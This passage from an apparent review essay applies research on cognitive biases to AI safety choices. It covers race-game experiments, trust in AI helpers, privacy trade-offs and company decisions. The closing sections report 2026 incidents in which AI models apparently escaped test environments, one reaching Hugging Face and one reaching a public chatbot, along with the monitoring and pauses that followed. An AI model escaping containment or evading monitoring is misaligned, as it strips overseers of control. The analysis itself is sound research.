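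These positive figures don't refute the claim either. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so people who like risk tend to end up in front. As Pham and colleagues explain about a similar pattern among AI models, the leaders would then look reckless even if being ahead had no effect on anyone's next move. This could also hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Nobody can use these data to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's existing taste for risk, because the players' own choices determined who was ahead.

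Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into four groups by playing style. Only 5.6% were in the group called "reciprocal catch-up", while 39.0% were cautious starters and 49.9% were aggressive starters who mostly responded in kind. These shares are rough because the groups overlap considerably, but they do not suggest that catching up was the main motive for most people.

Research on tournaments gives the claim some support. In the experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when it improved their standing against others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. The results also varied with the rules of the contest, gender, and whether people had won or lost before. Few of these studies used a repeated race in which risky moves both speed a player up and build up danger. They therefore make an effect of falling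 behind more plausible in general, but don't show how large it was in this experiment.

### Is being behind a kind of loss frame?

It could be for a player who takes the rival's position as the reference point, like the developer in the earlier example who accepted a bad launch after a rival's success. But the race's payoffs would lead a player who made no such comparison to behave in much the same way.

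Suppose the fifth round will be the last, the cap is 60%, and a player is half a step behind, having played Unsafe once while the rival has played it twice. Unsafe is then the player's better move whatever the rival does. If the rival plays Safe, the player can draw level by playing Unsafe. That gives the player half the prize with a 24% setback risk, worth 38 units on average, whereas playing Safe gives no prize. If the rival plays Unsafe, the player loses either way, but Unsafe pays more for the round.

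For a player who is half a step ahead, with two Unsafe moves to the rival's one, the better move depends on what the rival does. If the rival plays Safe, playing Safe keeps the lead and makes the prize worth 76, while playing Unsafe adds risk and cuts its value to 64. If the rival plays Unsafe, Safe leads to a tie worth 38, and Unsafe is better at 64. Someone who cares only about money therefore has more reason to take risks when behind than when ahead, even without treating any outcome as a loss.

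The experiment cannot show whether loss framing added to this incentive, because the descriptions participants read differed only in the size of the cap. Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the rules fixed, but only with AI models as players. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, never played Unsafe when the story was about technology, but played it up to about a third of the time in other stories. It also failed the comprehension test for that part of the study, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time, so its choices are a poor guide to how people would respond to different wording.

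A better test would start by randomly giving one player in each pair a half-step lead, so that being behind no longer reflected how someone had played. The experimenter could then pause the race and offer everyone a choice, unrelated to position, between 38 units for certain and a 76% chance of 50. Half the players would read the offer in those words. The others would read a version with the same final amounts and probabilities, in which they had been lent 50 units and could either give back 12 for certain or take a 24% chance of having to give back all 50.

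By the 1992 formulas, people should clearly prefer the sure amount under the gain wording (a value of 24.6 against 18.0) and be almost indifferent under the loss wording (−20.0 against −20.2). A difference between the wordings would be an ordinary framing effect. Comparing leading and trailing players who read the same wording would be more informative. The choice would not move anyone forward, so trailing players would have no reason to gamble more often to catch up. If they still did, being behind would itself be changing how they judged a risk.

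## Experiments with users of AI and with the public

Players in the race game decided how carefully to build an AI system, but none of them had to use it. Outside the laboratory, users decide whether to trust an AI system, whether to check its work and whether to pay more for a safer version. Developers have more reason to invest in safety if customers will pay for it. Some experiments have tested how losses, vague odds and default settings affect these choices, often with small amounts of real money at stake. Others have only measured what people think of AI after reading about it.

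### Choosing between a human and an AI

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs better. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested whether the prospect of a loss reduces it. When participants earned money for doing a task well, they strongly preferred help from a human to help from an AI, even if the AI had outperformed the human. When they started with money and lost some for doing badly, they delegated to humans and AIs at similar rates. The result held across different levels of task complexity and payment sizes. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to situational awareness, roughly how closely people attend to what is going on, which was higher when participants faced losses.

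Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected a similar result and found the opposite. They gave 200 students at Ostfalia University in Germany a tiring 50-round coding task. Half the students received a €5 note and learned that they might lose €3 of it on an investment. The other half earned €2 and had a chance of €3 more. Every student then had to leave the investment to either a robo-adviser (an automated investment program) or a human expert.

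| | Threat of loss | Chance of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before the investment | €5 | €2 |
| Robo-adviser | 30% chance of losing €3 | 70% chance of gaining €3 |
| Human expert | 40% chance of losing €3 | 60% chance of gaining €3 |
| Students who chose the human | 23 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

Everyone would finish with either €2 or €5, and the robo-adviser always gave the better chance of €5. Choosing the human cost €0.30 on average in both groups. The groups differed by 14 percentage points (*p* = 0.007, 95% interval about 4 to 24 points).

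Loss aversion should have had the opposite effect, making the robo-adviser more attractive to students who faced a loss. By the 1992 formulas, its better odds are worth 0.38 to a student who sees the outcomes as losses and 0.16 to one who sees them as gains. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing money already in hand felt more serious, and they cite earlier experiments in which people avoided algorithms more when the consequences were more severe. But they do not report asking the students how serious the decision seemed.

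Other findings also conflict. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people preferred to delegate to an AI rather than to a human, especially when the decision could bring losses. Bizer and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's advice but not in a computer's.

The results may conflict partly because the participants started with different preferences. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants favoured humans when they stood to gain, so the loss version could remove an aversion to AI. At Ostfalia only 9% chose the human in the gain version, which left little room for that figure to fall. The type of task could explain the different starting points. The Ostfalia students were making an investment, and National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), a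 press release about a large review of such studies, notes that people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, although they often prefer human decisions even when AI does better.

Losses do not always make people less sure of whichever helper they liked before. They may have done so in the first two experiments, but in Candrian and Scherer's, people already preferred the AI and losses strengthened that preference. Situational awareness does not explain the Ostfalia result, since students who paid more attention should have noticed that the robo-adviser had better odds.

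A more promising explanation is that the experiments offered different alternatives. Candrian and Scherer connect delegation with a wish to stay in control, and note that people often delegate too little to other humans. If the threat of a loss makes people especially reluctant to hand control to another person, they will delegate less to humans, and AI will look more popular by comparison even if their trust in it hasn't increased. This could explain both Candrian and Scherer's result and Bockstedt and Buckman's. The same effect could not occur at Ostfalia, because the students had to give up control to one adviser or the other.

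Without an experiment that varies these features one at a time, nobody can say in general whether emphasising losses makes users trust AI more. A hospital could describe a diagnostic system as a way to "miss fewer tumours" or to "find more tumours", and these results do not show which description would persuade more doctors to use it. Refusing to delegate is also not always an error. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes automated decision-making as giving up control in exchange for better outcomes, and a student who gave up €0.30 to have a person in charge may have thought that was worth €0.30.

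### Leaving too much to a helper

People can also rely on an AI more than its performance justifies. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, asked 400 Americans to turn two on-screen dials to find the most valuable combination of settings. There were 576 combinations, and participants could learn the value of one only by trying it. Each person solved two puzzles alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one dial. The helper was a simple search program, far weaker than current AI systems, and participants did not know how it worked.

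Half the participants saw their scores as points gained, from 0 to 100, and the other half saw them as points lost, from −100 to 0. In both versions, a higher number earned a larger bonus.

When the helper joined in, people in the loss group tried about 20 fewer settings than they had alone, and people in the gain group about 6 fewer. The gain group's scores hardly changed. The loss group's scores fell by 0.186, from an overall average of about 3.7, which is a drop of about 0.28 standard deviations. (Two sentences in the article describe the loss group as doing better, but its other figures and its discussion section show that it did worse.)

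Gurney and colleagues conclude that some participants, particularly in the loss group, trusted the helper too much. That is plausible, but tiredness could have contributed, because everyone worked alone first. The loss group had also tried more settings than the gain group when working alone, so it had more room to reduce its effort and perhaps more reason to be tired. The helper compared two combinations each time the participant moved a dial, so 20 fewer attempts did not mean 20 fewer combinations examined.

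The researchers also told half the participants the best possible score in each puzzle. These people cut their search by about 6 settings, compared with 19 for people who weren't told, but their scores still fell by 0.121. Similarly, a company could get its staff to spend longer checking an AI's work without finding more of its mistakes.

### A known risk and a vague one

Users rarely know how likely an AI system is to harm them. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options with unknown probabilities that goes beyond a dislike of risk. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn if red wins a prize, and also if black wins. No estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both preferences, because fewer red balls would mean more black ones.

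In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague odds also put people off using AI. Their 610 participants visited a simulated online shop where a standard basket was worth 20 coins and one personalised by AI was worth 35. (Fifty coins were worth $1.) Anyone who chose the AI had to share personal data and risked paying 30 coins more for a later purchase. Some participants were told that the risk was 30%, while others were told only that it was between 10% and 50%.

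The researchers also varied the reason for the extra charge. In two groups, the participant's data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would use it to raise the price. The data was age, gender and income range in one group, and answers about attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing in the other. In a neutral group, participants gave the AI their age, gender and income range, but a lottery decided who paid the charge. The possible costs were the same in every group.

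| Share who chose the AI | Risk of 30% | Risk of 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | about 50% | 56% |
| Possible leak of preference data | about 50% | 42% |
| Possible leak of demographic data | about 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak made no difference to adoption when the risk was known, but when the risk was vague, it lowered adoption by 14 points for preference data (*p* = 0.048) and by 22 points for demographic data (*p* = 0.002).

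Erlei and colleagues point out that classic ambiguity aversion cannot explain this. If people simply disliked unknown odds, the vague range should have reduced adoption in the lottery group too, but adoption in that group was no lower with the range than with the known 30%.

They suggest instead that vague odds made people pessimistic, and that this pessimism combined with a dislike of having their data leaked. Suppose someone thinks a leak has probability *p* and would accept a cost of *c* coins to avoid the unpleasantness of being exposed to one. The AI is worth using if

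$$35 - 30p - c > 20, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 15 - 30p$$

At a known risk of 30%, the AI is worth using unless *c* is 6 coins or more. If a person who sees only the range assumes a 45% risk, a dislike worth 1.5 coins is enough to stop them from using it. A mild dislike of leaks could therefore change the decision only when the odds are vague.

This explanation is incomplete. About half of the lottery group turned down the AI at a known 30% risk, even though using it would have earned them 6 coins more on average. If the range made people this cautious expect worse odds, they should have become less willing to use the AI, but their willingness did not fall. The explanation works only if vague odds make people pessimistic about leaks in particular. That might happen if people bring suspicions from everyday life, where a company with a low leak rate has good reason to publish it.

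The result also needs replication. The reported tests compare the leak groups with the lottery group separately for known and vague odds. A stricter test would check whether the threat of a leak has a larger effect when the odds are vague than when they are known. With roughly 100 people in each of the six groups, that comparison has a margin of error of about 19 points. The 22-point drop for demographic data narrowly exceeds that margin, but the 14-point drop for preference data does not. Earlier evidence is also mixed. In an experiment by Sachs and Schnurr that Erlei and colleagues review, people preferred not to know the chance of a privacy violation when it was linked to losses.

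Someone who reads "10% to 50%" and assumes 45% has not clearly made a mistake, because the instructions did not rule that out. But if a developer replaces "your data may leak" with "there is a 30% chance that your data will leak", many more people might use the product even though it is no safer. Erlei and colleagues recommend giving users concrete probabilities where possible. This helps users if the number is right, but a developer that confidently reports a wrong number could make users less cautious than they should be.

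### What people pay for a safeguard

Erlei and colleagues then offered participants a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round of shopping. The lottery group could instead buy the AI service without the lottery. Each person bid between 0 and 30 coins, and a computer drew a random price in the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the label is worth, because a higher bid only adds the chance of paying too much.

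The label is worth at most 15 coins, which is all the AI adds to the standard basket. A person who pays 18 for it ends up with 17 coins, while a person who takes the standard basket without buying the label gets 20. People who had used the AI in the first round had already shown that they could tolerate the risk, so they should have bid less than 15. Instead they bid 17.7 on average, while those who had avoided the AI bid 13.6.

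The overbidding is hard to explain even with prospect theory. Users who knew the risk was 30% bid 17.3 coins to remove an expected cost of 9. Under the theory's 1992 formulas, someone who sees the extra charge as a loss would pay up to 8.4 coins for the label. Someone who already counts the 30 coins as lost, and so sees avoiding the charge as a gain, would pay up to 15.3. Bids were about as high in the lottery group, which suggests that people valued certainty more than privacy.

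Erlei and colleagues interpret the average bid of close to 15 as a sign that people are willing to bear the full cost of unsafe AI, but this is weak evidence because 15 was also the middle of the permitted range. People bidding at random would average 15 too. The procedure is also easy to misunderstand. Someone who bid 18 and won would pay only 9 coins on average, so a high bid may have seemed harmless. The difference between users and non-users is harder to dismiss, since both groups had the same range.

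People raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins after learning that their data had leaked, whereas losing the lottery made almost no difference. Those whose data had leaked were also far more likely than others to use the AI in the second round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have become used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could have suffered a leak, so the result may only reflect an existing preference for the AI. A similar problem affects the finding that 80% of people with a label used the AI in the second round, compared with 43% of those without one. Users of the AI had bid more, so they were more likely to get the label.

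Buyers have less reason to pay for privacy in real products than in the experiment, where the label worked perfectly and its benefit came within minutes. Real privacy labels are sometimes inaccurate, and a leak may cause harm years later or not at all. In field experiments that Erlei and colleagues review, many consumers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. Other studies they cite found that people demand a lot of money to reveal sensitive facts but will pay comparatively little to protect the same facts. Loss aversion would predict this if people see giving up privacy as a loss and protecting it as a gain.

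Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of risk preferences on consumers' reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles*, asked car buyers in a Chinese survey to choose between hypothetical self-driving and conventional cars. The buyers' choices implied that they would pay 30,710 yuan more for a private self-driving car with better data security, and 28,880 yuan more for one that freed the driver from liability for crashes. Those who were more willing to take risks were more inclined to choose a self-driving car.

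Liang and colleagues used the conventional car as the reference point and found that people were more sensitive to losses than to gains. They mention higher prices and running costs as losses, and a shorter walk at the end of the journey as a gain. If loss aversion is the reason, a safeguard that makes a self-driving car more expensive than a conventional one should deter buyers more than the same safeguard on a car that remains cheaper than a conventional one. But some of the difference may arise because people care more about money than about a minute's walk.

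The survey also provides limited evidence on whether buyers treat the purchase price and later running costs as separate charges. People would pay only 3,582 yuan more for a car that cost 1,000 yuan a year less to run, an amount they would recover in under four years. If they kept the car for ten years, this would imply that they discount future savings by about 25% a year. Mental accounting could produce this pattern if buyers assign the price and the running costs to different mental accounts. Buyers who are short of cash or doubt that the savings will appear would answer the same way.

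If buyers do give the upfront price extra weight, a company would find it easier to sell a safeguard for 1,000 yuan a year than for 5,000 yuan upfront. Erlei and colleagues could not test this kind of effect because they offered the label to everyone as a separate purchase. A direct test would sell the same safeguard at the same total cost to two groups of customers, listing it separately on one group's bills and including it in the product's price for the other.

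### Defaults and warnings

Many users keep whatever safeguard setting the developer chose. In *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of defaults in a preregistered survey of 1,734 people in the United States and Europe. They described Smart-Scan, an imaginary app that reads a person's emails to help them write better ones. Some participants read that the app would be on by default, and others that they would have to activate it. Some also received more detail about the privacy risks to themselves and to the people they wrote to.

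Neither change had a reliable effect. Willingness to use the app was 1.8 percentage points lower when people had to activate it and 3.3 points lower when they were given the extra detail about risks. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the survey rules out large effects but not modest ones. When Brandimarte and colleagues applied stricter rules about whose answers to include, the extra detail did reduce willingness.

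The location of the data mattered more. People were 8 to 11 points more willing to use the app if it stored their data in the European Union rather than in Hong Kong. This preference may be reasonable rather than a bias, since European law gives strong protection to personal data, and users can know something about that law even if they cannot judge an app's security.

The survey's weak result for defaults probably does not carry over to real products. A default works mainly on people who never open the settings and so leave it in place, but everyone in the survey had to read about the app and give an answer. Erlei and colleagues cite experiments in which default settings and interface layout strongly affected how much people disclosed, although the actual risk was the same. A developer that wants users to keep a safeguard on still has good reason to turn it on by default.

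### Opinions after reading about AI

The other experiments on public messages about AI measured opinions rather than choices. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of language that attributes human abilities to a system. Participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems. The anthropomorphic version included the sentence "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked participants for their opinions before and after the reading, and analysed answers from 815 people.

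The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured the hypothesis of no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures covered views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether safety testing works, among other topics. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still build up over years of reading the news.

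Another 97 of the 815 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, for which this ratio, the Bayes factor, was about 37. By a standard approximation, the shifts were roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations. The articles did not clearly change opinions about losing control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to developers.

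The change in confidence about testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall without anyone changing their mind. The main analysis compared these 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the other participants, who answered the same questions, would have been a better test. The result about society does not have this problem, because that question was the same both times.

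The warnings were emphasis frames that gave readers new claims and arguments, so the change in opinion is not evidence of bias. The human-like wording comes closer to equivalency framing because Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, though some of their edits shifted attention from a system to the company using it. Content affected opinions much more than style did in this experiment.

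News articles about robots at work also had small effects. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,151 people in Germany one of six short articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Each article was positive or negative, and dealt with safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. Participants then rated such robots in general. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the difference, measured in standard deviations.

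| | Negative article | Positive article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8% | 61.4% | 0.31 |
| Benefits | 62.8% | 64.8% | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 56.8% | 60.0% | 0.16 |

(The article labels the first row "perceived risks", but the numbers only make sense as ratings of safety.)

These differences don't reveal an error of judgement either, because the articles made opposite predictions. One positive article reported that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and its negative counterpart that they would rise by 30%. A reader who believed either article *should* have changed their opinion of the robots. The small effects may mean that readers gave little weight to a single news story. Readers did notice the slant, since they rated the positive and negative articles very differently for how positive and how frightening they were.

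Brauner and colleagues also conclude that after a negative article, people who saw more risk gave less weight to the benefits. The direction of this result is doubtful because the signs in their regression table suggest that the calculation used ratings of safety rather than risk. In that case, people who saw more risk gave more weight to the benefits. The positive articles produced no such interaction between perceived risk and benefits.

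### Why changed opinions may not change choices

In a questionnaire at the end of the privacy experiment, people facing a possible data leak reported much stronger feelings of betrayal than people facing the lottery. These feelings were about equally strong whether the odds were known or vague, but the threat of a leak reduced use of the AI only when the odds were vague. Asking only about feelings would not have revealed this difference in behaviour. People who had used the AI reported less betrayal than those who had avoided it. They may have chosen the AI because leaks bothered them less, or they may have played down the problem afterwards to justify their choice.

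Privacy researchers have found a similar gap in many other settings and call it the privacy paradox. People say they care about their data and then give it away for a small convenience. Some may be acting against their own aims, but others may care about privacy and still value the convenience more. Erlei and colleagues note that people also cannot act on a preference for safe products if they cannot tell which ones are safe.

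Hypothetical choices have a related weakness. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday tasks people would hand over to AI, warns that stated preferences may change once users experience real errors, benefits or inconvenience. Most participants were already familiar with AI, but they were judging imagined situations. The same caution applies to the studies of self-driving car buyers and the imaginary email app.

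Even when people really change their opinions, the effect on safety spending can be unclear. Readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment became less confident that testing makes AI safe. One reader might conclude that companies should spend far more on testing, and another that testing wastes money and governments should restrict the systems instead. Either might keep using a chatbot as before, because their own use barely affects the risk of a catastrophe. Their opinions would then matter mainly through their votes and what they ask of regulators, which none of these experiments measured.

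## What real decisions by AI companies and governments can show

When a company stops training a model or a government restricts one, the stakes are far higher than in any experiment. The decision is also harder to interpret, because nobody has held incentives or information constant. Claims that biases distort decisions about AI safety therefore rest mostly on laboratory findings about other topics. Several decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 provide a rough check on some of these claims.

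### Two catalogues of bias

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies research on biases to disasters that could affect all of humanity, including those caused by AI. Yudkowsky argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake. Most of his evidence comes from experiments on other matters, such as how long students expect a thesis to take, but some of it concerns experts. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. However, they all judged the same embankment, so a single shared mistake could explain every miss.

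Yudkowsky also warns that people tend to use research on overconfidence to dismiss their opponents' certainty but not to question their own. This warning applies to anyone who attributes an AI company's decisions to bias, and to a company that does the same with its critics' views.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) extends the list to about 20 biases that might affect developers, policymakers and the public. Davies and Roy-Stang started from existing lists, including Yudkowsky's and one for project managers, and chose biases by their "perceived relevance to alignment" (making AI systems behave as people intend). They then dropped any that had less convincing evidence or for which they could find no meaningful AI example. This is a reasonable way to collect hypotheses, but it can't show how common the biases are among AI developers,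 because a bias stayed on the list only if the researchers could think of a way it might matter.

They propose experiments for many of the biases but report no results. Their framing experiment also needs some changes. It would describe an AI safety measure as having either a one in three chance of saving everyone or a one in three chance that nobody will die. The disease problem it is based on also offered a sure option. With only the gamble, the experiment would be closer to a test of attribute framing.

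Many predictions about cognitive biases also allow for errors in either direction. A film could plausibly make people overestimate or underestimate the danger of AI, depending on whether it was frightening or cheerful. A company's caution and its recklessness could therefore both count as evidence of the same bias, unless somebody has recorded what its staff had seen.

### Four biases that could affect safety spending

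People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that people's errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how much two newspapers had reported each cause of death. Editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable, so the newspapers did not necessarily cause the errors.

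Availability bias would lead companies and governments to spend too little on AI harms that have never happened, then rush to spend after one happens. Yudkowsky gives the example of American aviation officials banning box-cutters from planes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which he regards as too specific a lesson. But reacting to an accident can be reasonable. If experts thought an accident was almost impossible and it happens, they have good reason to think they were wrong.

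Scope insensitivity means responding similarly to problems of very different sizes. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk from drinking water and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. Probability weighting can't explain this. Even when extended far below the range where it fits, the 1992 formula implies that the larger risk should count about 80 times as much, but people would pay only about four times as much to remove it.

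These were hypothetical payments by private citizens, who may have named whatever they would normally give to a good cause. Companies have another reason to ignore scale. A company worth $10 billion loses at most $10 billion whether its model causes $20 billion or $200 billion of damage, so limited liability alone could explain a safety budget that is the same in both cases.

Sunk cost bias is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by asking people to imagine running an airline with $1 million of research money left. They could spend it on a plane that radar cannot detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. 85% of participants would spend the money if the company had already put $9 million into the project and was 90% of the way through, but only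 17% would if the project had not yet started. The $9 million was gone whether or not the company continued. A real executive might also have a personal reason to continue, since cancelling a project can look like admitting a mistake.

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Foam debris regularly struck space shuttles during launch without destroying them, until a strike in 2003 led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only some people also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it took more risk, although the near misses should have made no difference if the failure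 data were complete.

How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to later risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios in which a hurricane threatened a home or a cruise, or a storm threatened an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and prepared less. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Both descriptions fit the same event, so this is close to a framing effect.

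AI developers rarely have complete failure data, and without it, feeling safer after a near miss can be partly reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks an escape by one of its AI agents causes serious damage either 10% of the time or 40% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Its estimate is therefore 25%. After five harmless escapes, the lower figure looks much more likely:

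$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5 + 0.6^5} \approx 0.88$$

The estimated chance that an escape causes damage falls to about 13.5%. But the developer has also learned how often its agents escape. If it had expected one escape in 100 training runs and has now seen five, the expected number of damaging escapes per 100 runs rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. The developer makes a mistake if it notices that the escapes caused no damage but overlooks how many there were.

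### A promised share of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this research had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, after its two leaders left.

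OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety created something like a separate safety budget, so mental accounting alone predicts that the company would readily hand it over. Loss aversion could explain the reported refusals if managers whose products were already using the chips felt each transfer as a loss and gave it more weight than an equal gain in safety.

An incentive account also predicts refusals. A promise of this kind brings praise and helps recruitment immediately, while the company only has to give up resources later and nobody outside it can check whether it delivers. The account predicts that OpenAI refused requests when its products needed the chips and granted them when chips were idle.

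Internal records could help to separate the two explanations. If managers refused to release chips that were earning little or nothing, attachment to existing allocations would explain the refusals better than commercial pressure would. If all the chips they kept were serving paying customers, commercial pressure could explain the refusals without loss aversion. OpenAI has not published such records.

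The 20% promise was also vaguer than it sounds. It was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if that power later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI could also have intended to provide most of it in the fourth year. People may therefore disagree about whether OpenAI kept the promise partly because they read the same words differently, as with the "200 people" in the disease problem.

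### A pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company plans to have as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy so that a decision to pause depends partly on whether it leads its rivals.

Bias could lead a company that uses its rivals as a reference point to gamble so that it doesn't fall behind. The laboratory race game gave only weak evidence of this.

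An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leads to the same policy. Suppose a pause would spare a company $25 million of expected damage. If the company is far ahead, the pause costs it $10 million in delayed sales. If rivals are close, they take its customers and the pause costs it $40 million. The company should therefore pause only when it is far ahead, and it can conclude this without treating anything as a loss relative to its rivals. It might also adopt the policy out of concern for the public, if it believes that pausing in a close race would only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

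These explanations all predict the same condition, so the policy's text can't distinguish them. Anthropic's response to a binding agreement to pause among the leading companies would be more revealing. If its reason is that rivals would take its customers or cause the harm themselves, it should be willing to pause once they have to pause too, even if it is behind at the time. A company that simply dislikes being behind might refuse, since the agreement would keep it in second place. But being second can also cost money for years, so a refusal would not prove bias.

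Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model after revising its policy, so the revised policy evidently did not stop it from slowing down in a close race. The delay is weak evidence about the condition itself, because a company can choose to delay when its policy doesn't require a pause.

A company's promise to pause only when it is ahead may also affect its rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down as well. A conditional promise is a weaker commitment, and rivals who want the company to keep racing can prevent a pause by staying close.

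### Two pauses in training at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. When the post appeared, smaller-scale training and evaluations were under way, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

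Availability bias predicts a strong reaction to a dramatic accident, precautions against accidents of the same kind, and a return to normal as the memory fades. An explanation based on incentives predicts measures that reassure customers and officials. Companies were under pressure to take such measures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitors after models had escaped during testing. An unbiased company under no pressure might also have paused, because it had just learned that its models were harder to contain than it had thought.

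Availability does not easily explain some details of the response. OpenAI says it also slowed down because of early evidence that its coming model Astra might have what its safety rules call a critical level of hacking ability. That evidence involved no victims and no dramatic story. Yet on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached this level, it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. New information about the model explains that rule, at least, better than a vivid memory of the break-in does.

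OpenAI also says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Publicity alone would be a weak reason to accept that much expense and delay. The company says it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, whereas a company thinking only of sales would have started with its next product. But these are OpenAI's own statements, and a company trying to reassure people has a reason to emphasise how burdensome its precautions are.

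(The 20% here has nothing to do with the 20% in the 2023 promise. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its computing, for example, monitoring would add 2% to the total.)

A second incident in September is a better test of near-miss bias, because little harm seems to have resulted. An agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

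OpenAI did not just fix the fault and carry on, as a company that treated near misses as successes would have. But this doesn't show that its managers don't have the bias. Two months after a real break-in, they could easily have seen the new escape as a disaster that almost happened, an interpretation that made people more careful in the study by Tinsley and colleagues. They also knew that outsiders were watching.

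The delay in stopping the run might suggest some reluctance to interrupt expensive work, or staff may have spent the time finding out what had happened. In August OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It isn't clear that the September alert was one of these.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. A pause that was only for show would not have needed this work. But finding the flaws does not prove that the decision to pause was unbiased, because a company that overreacted to a vivid incident might have found them too.

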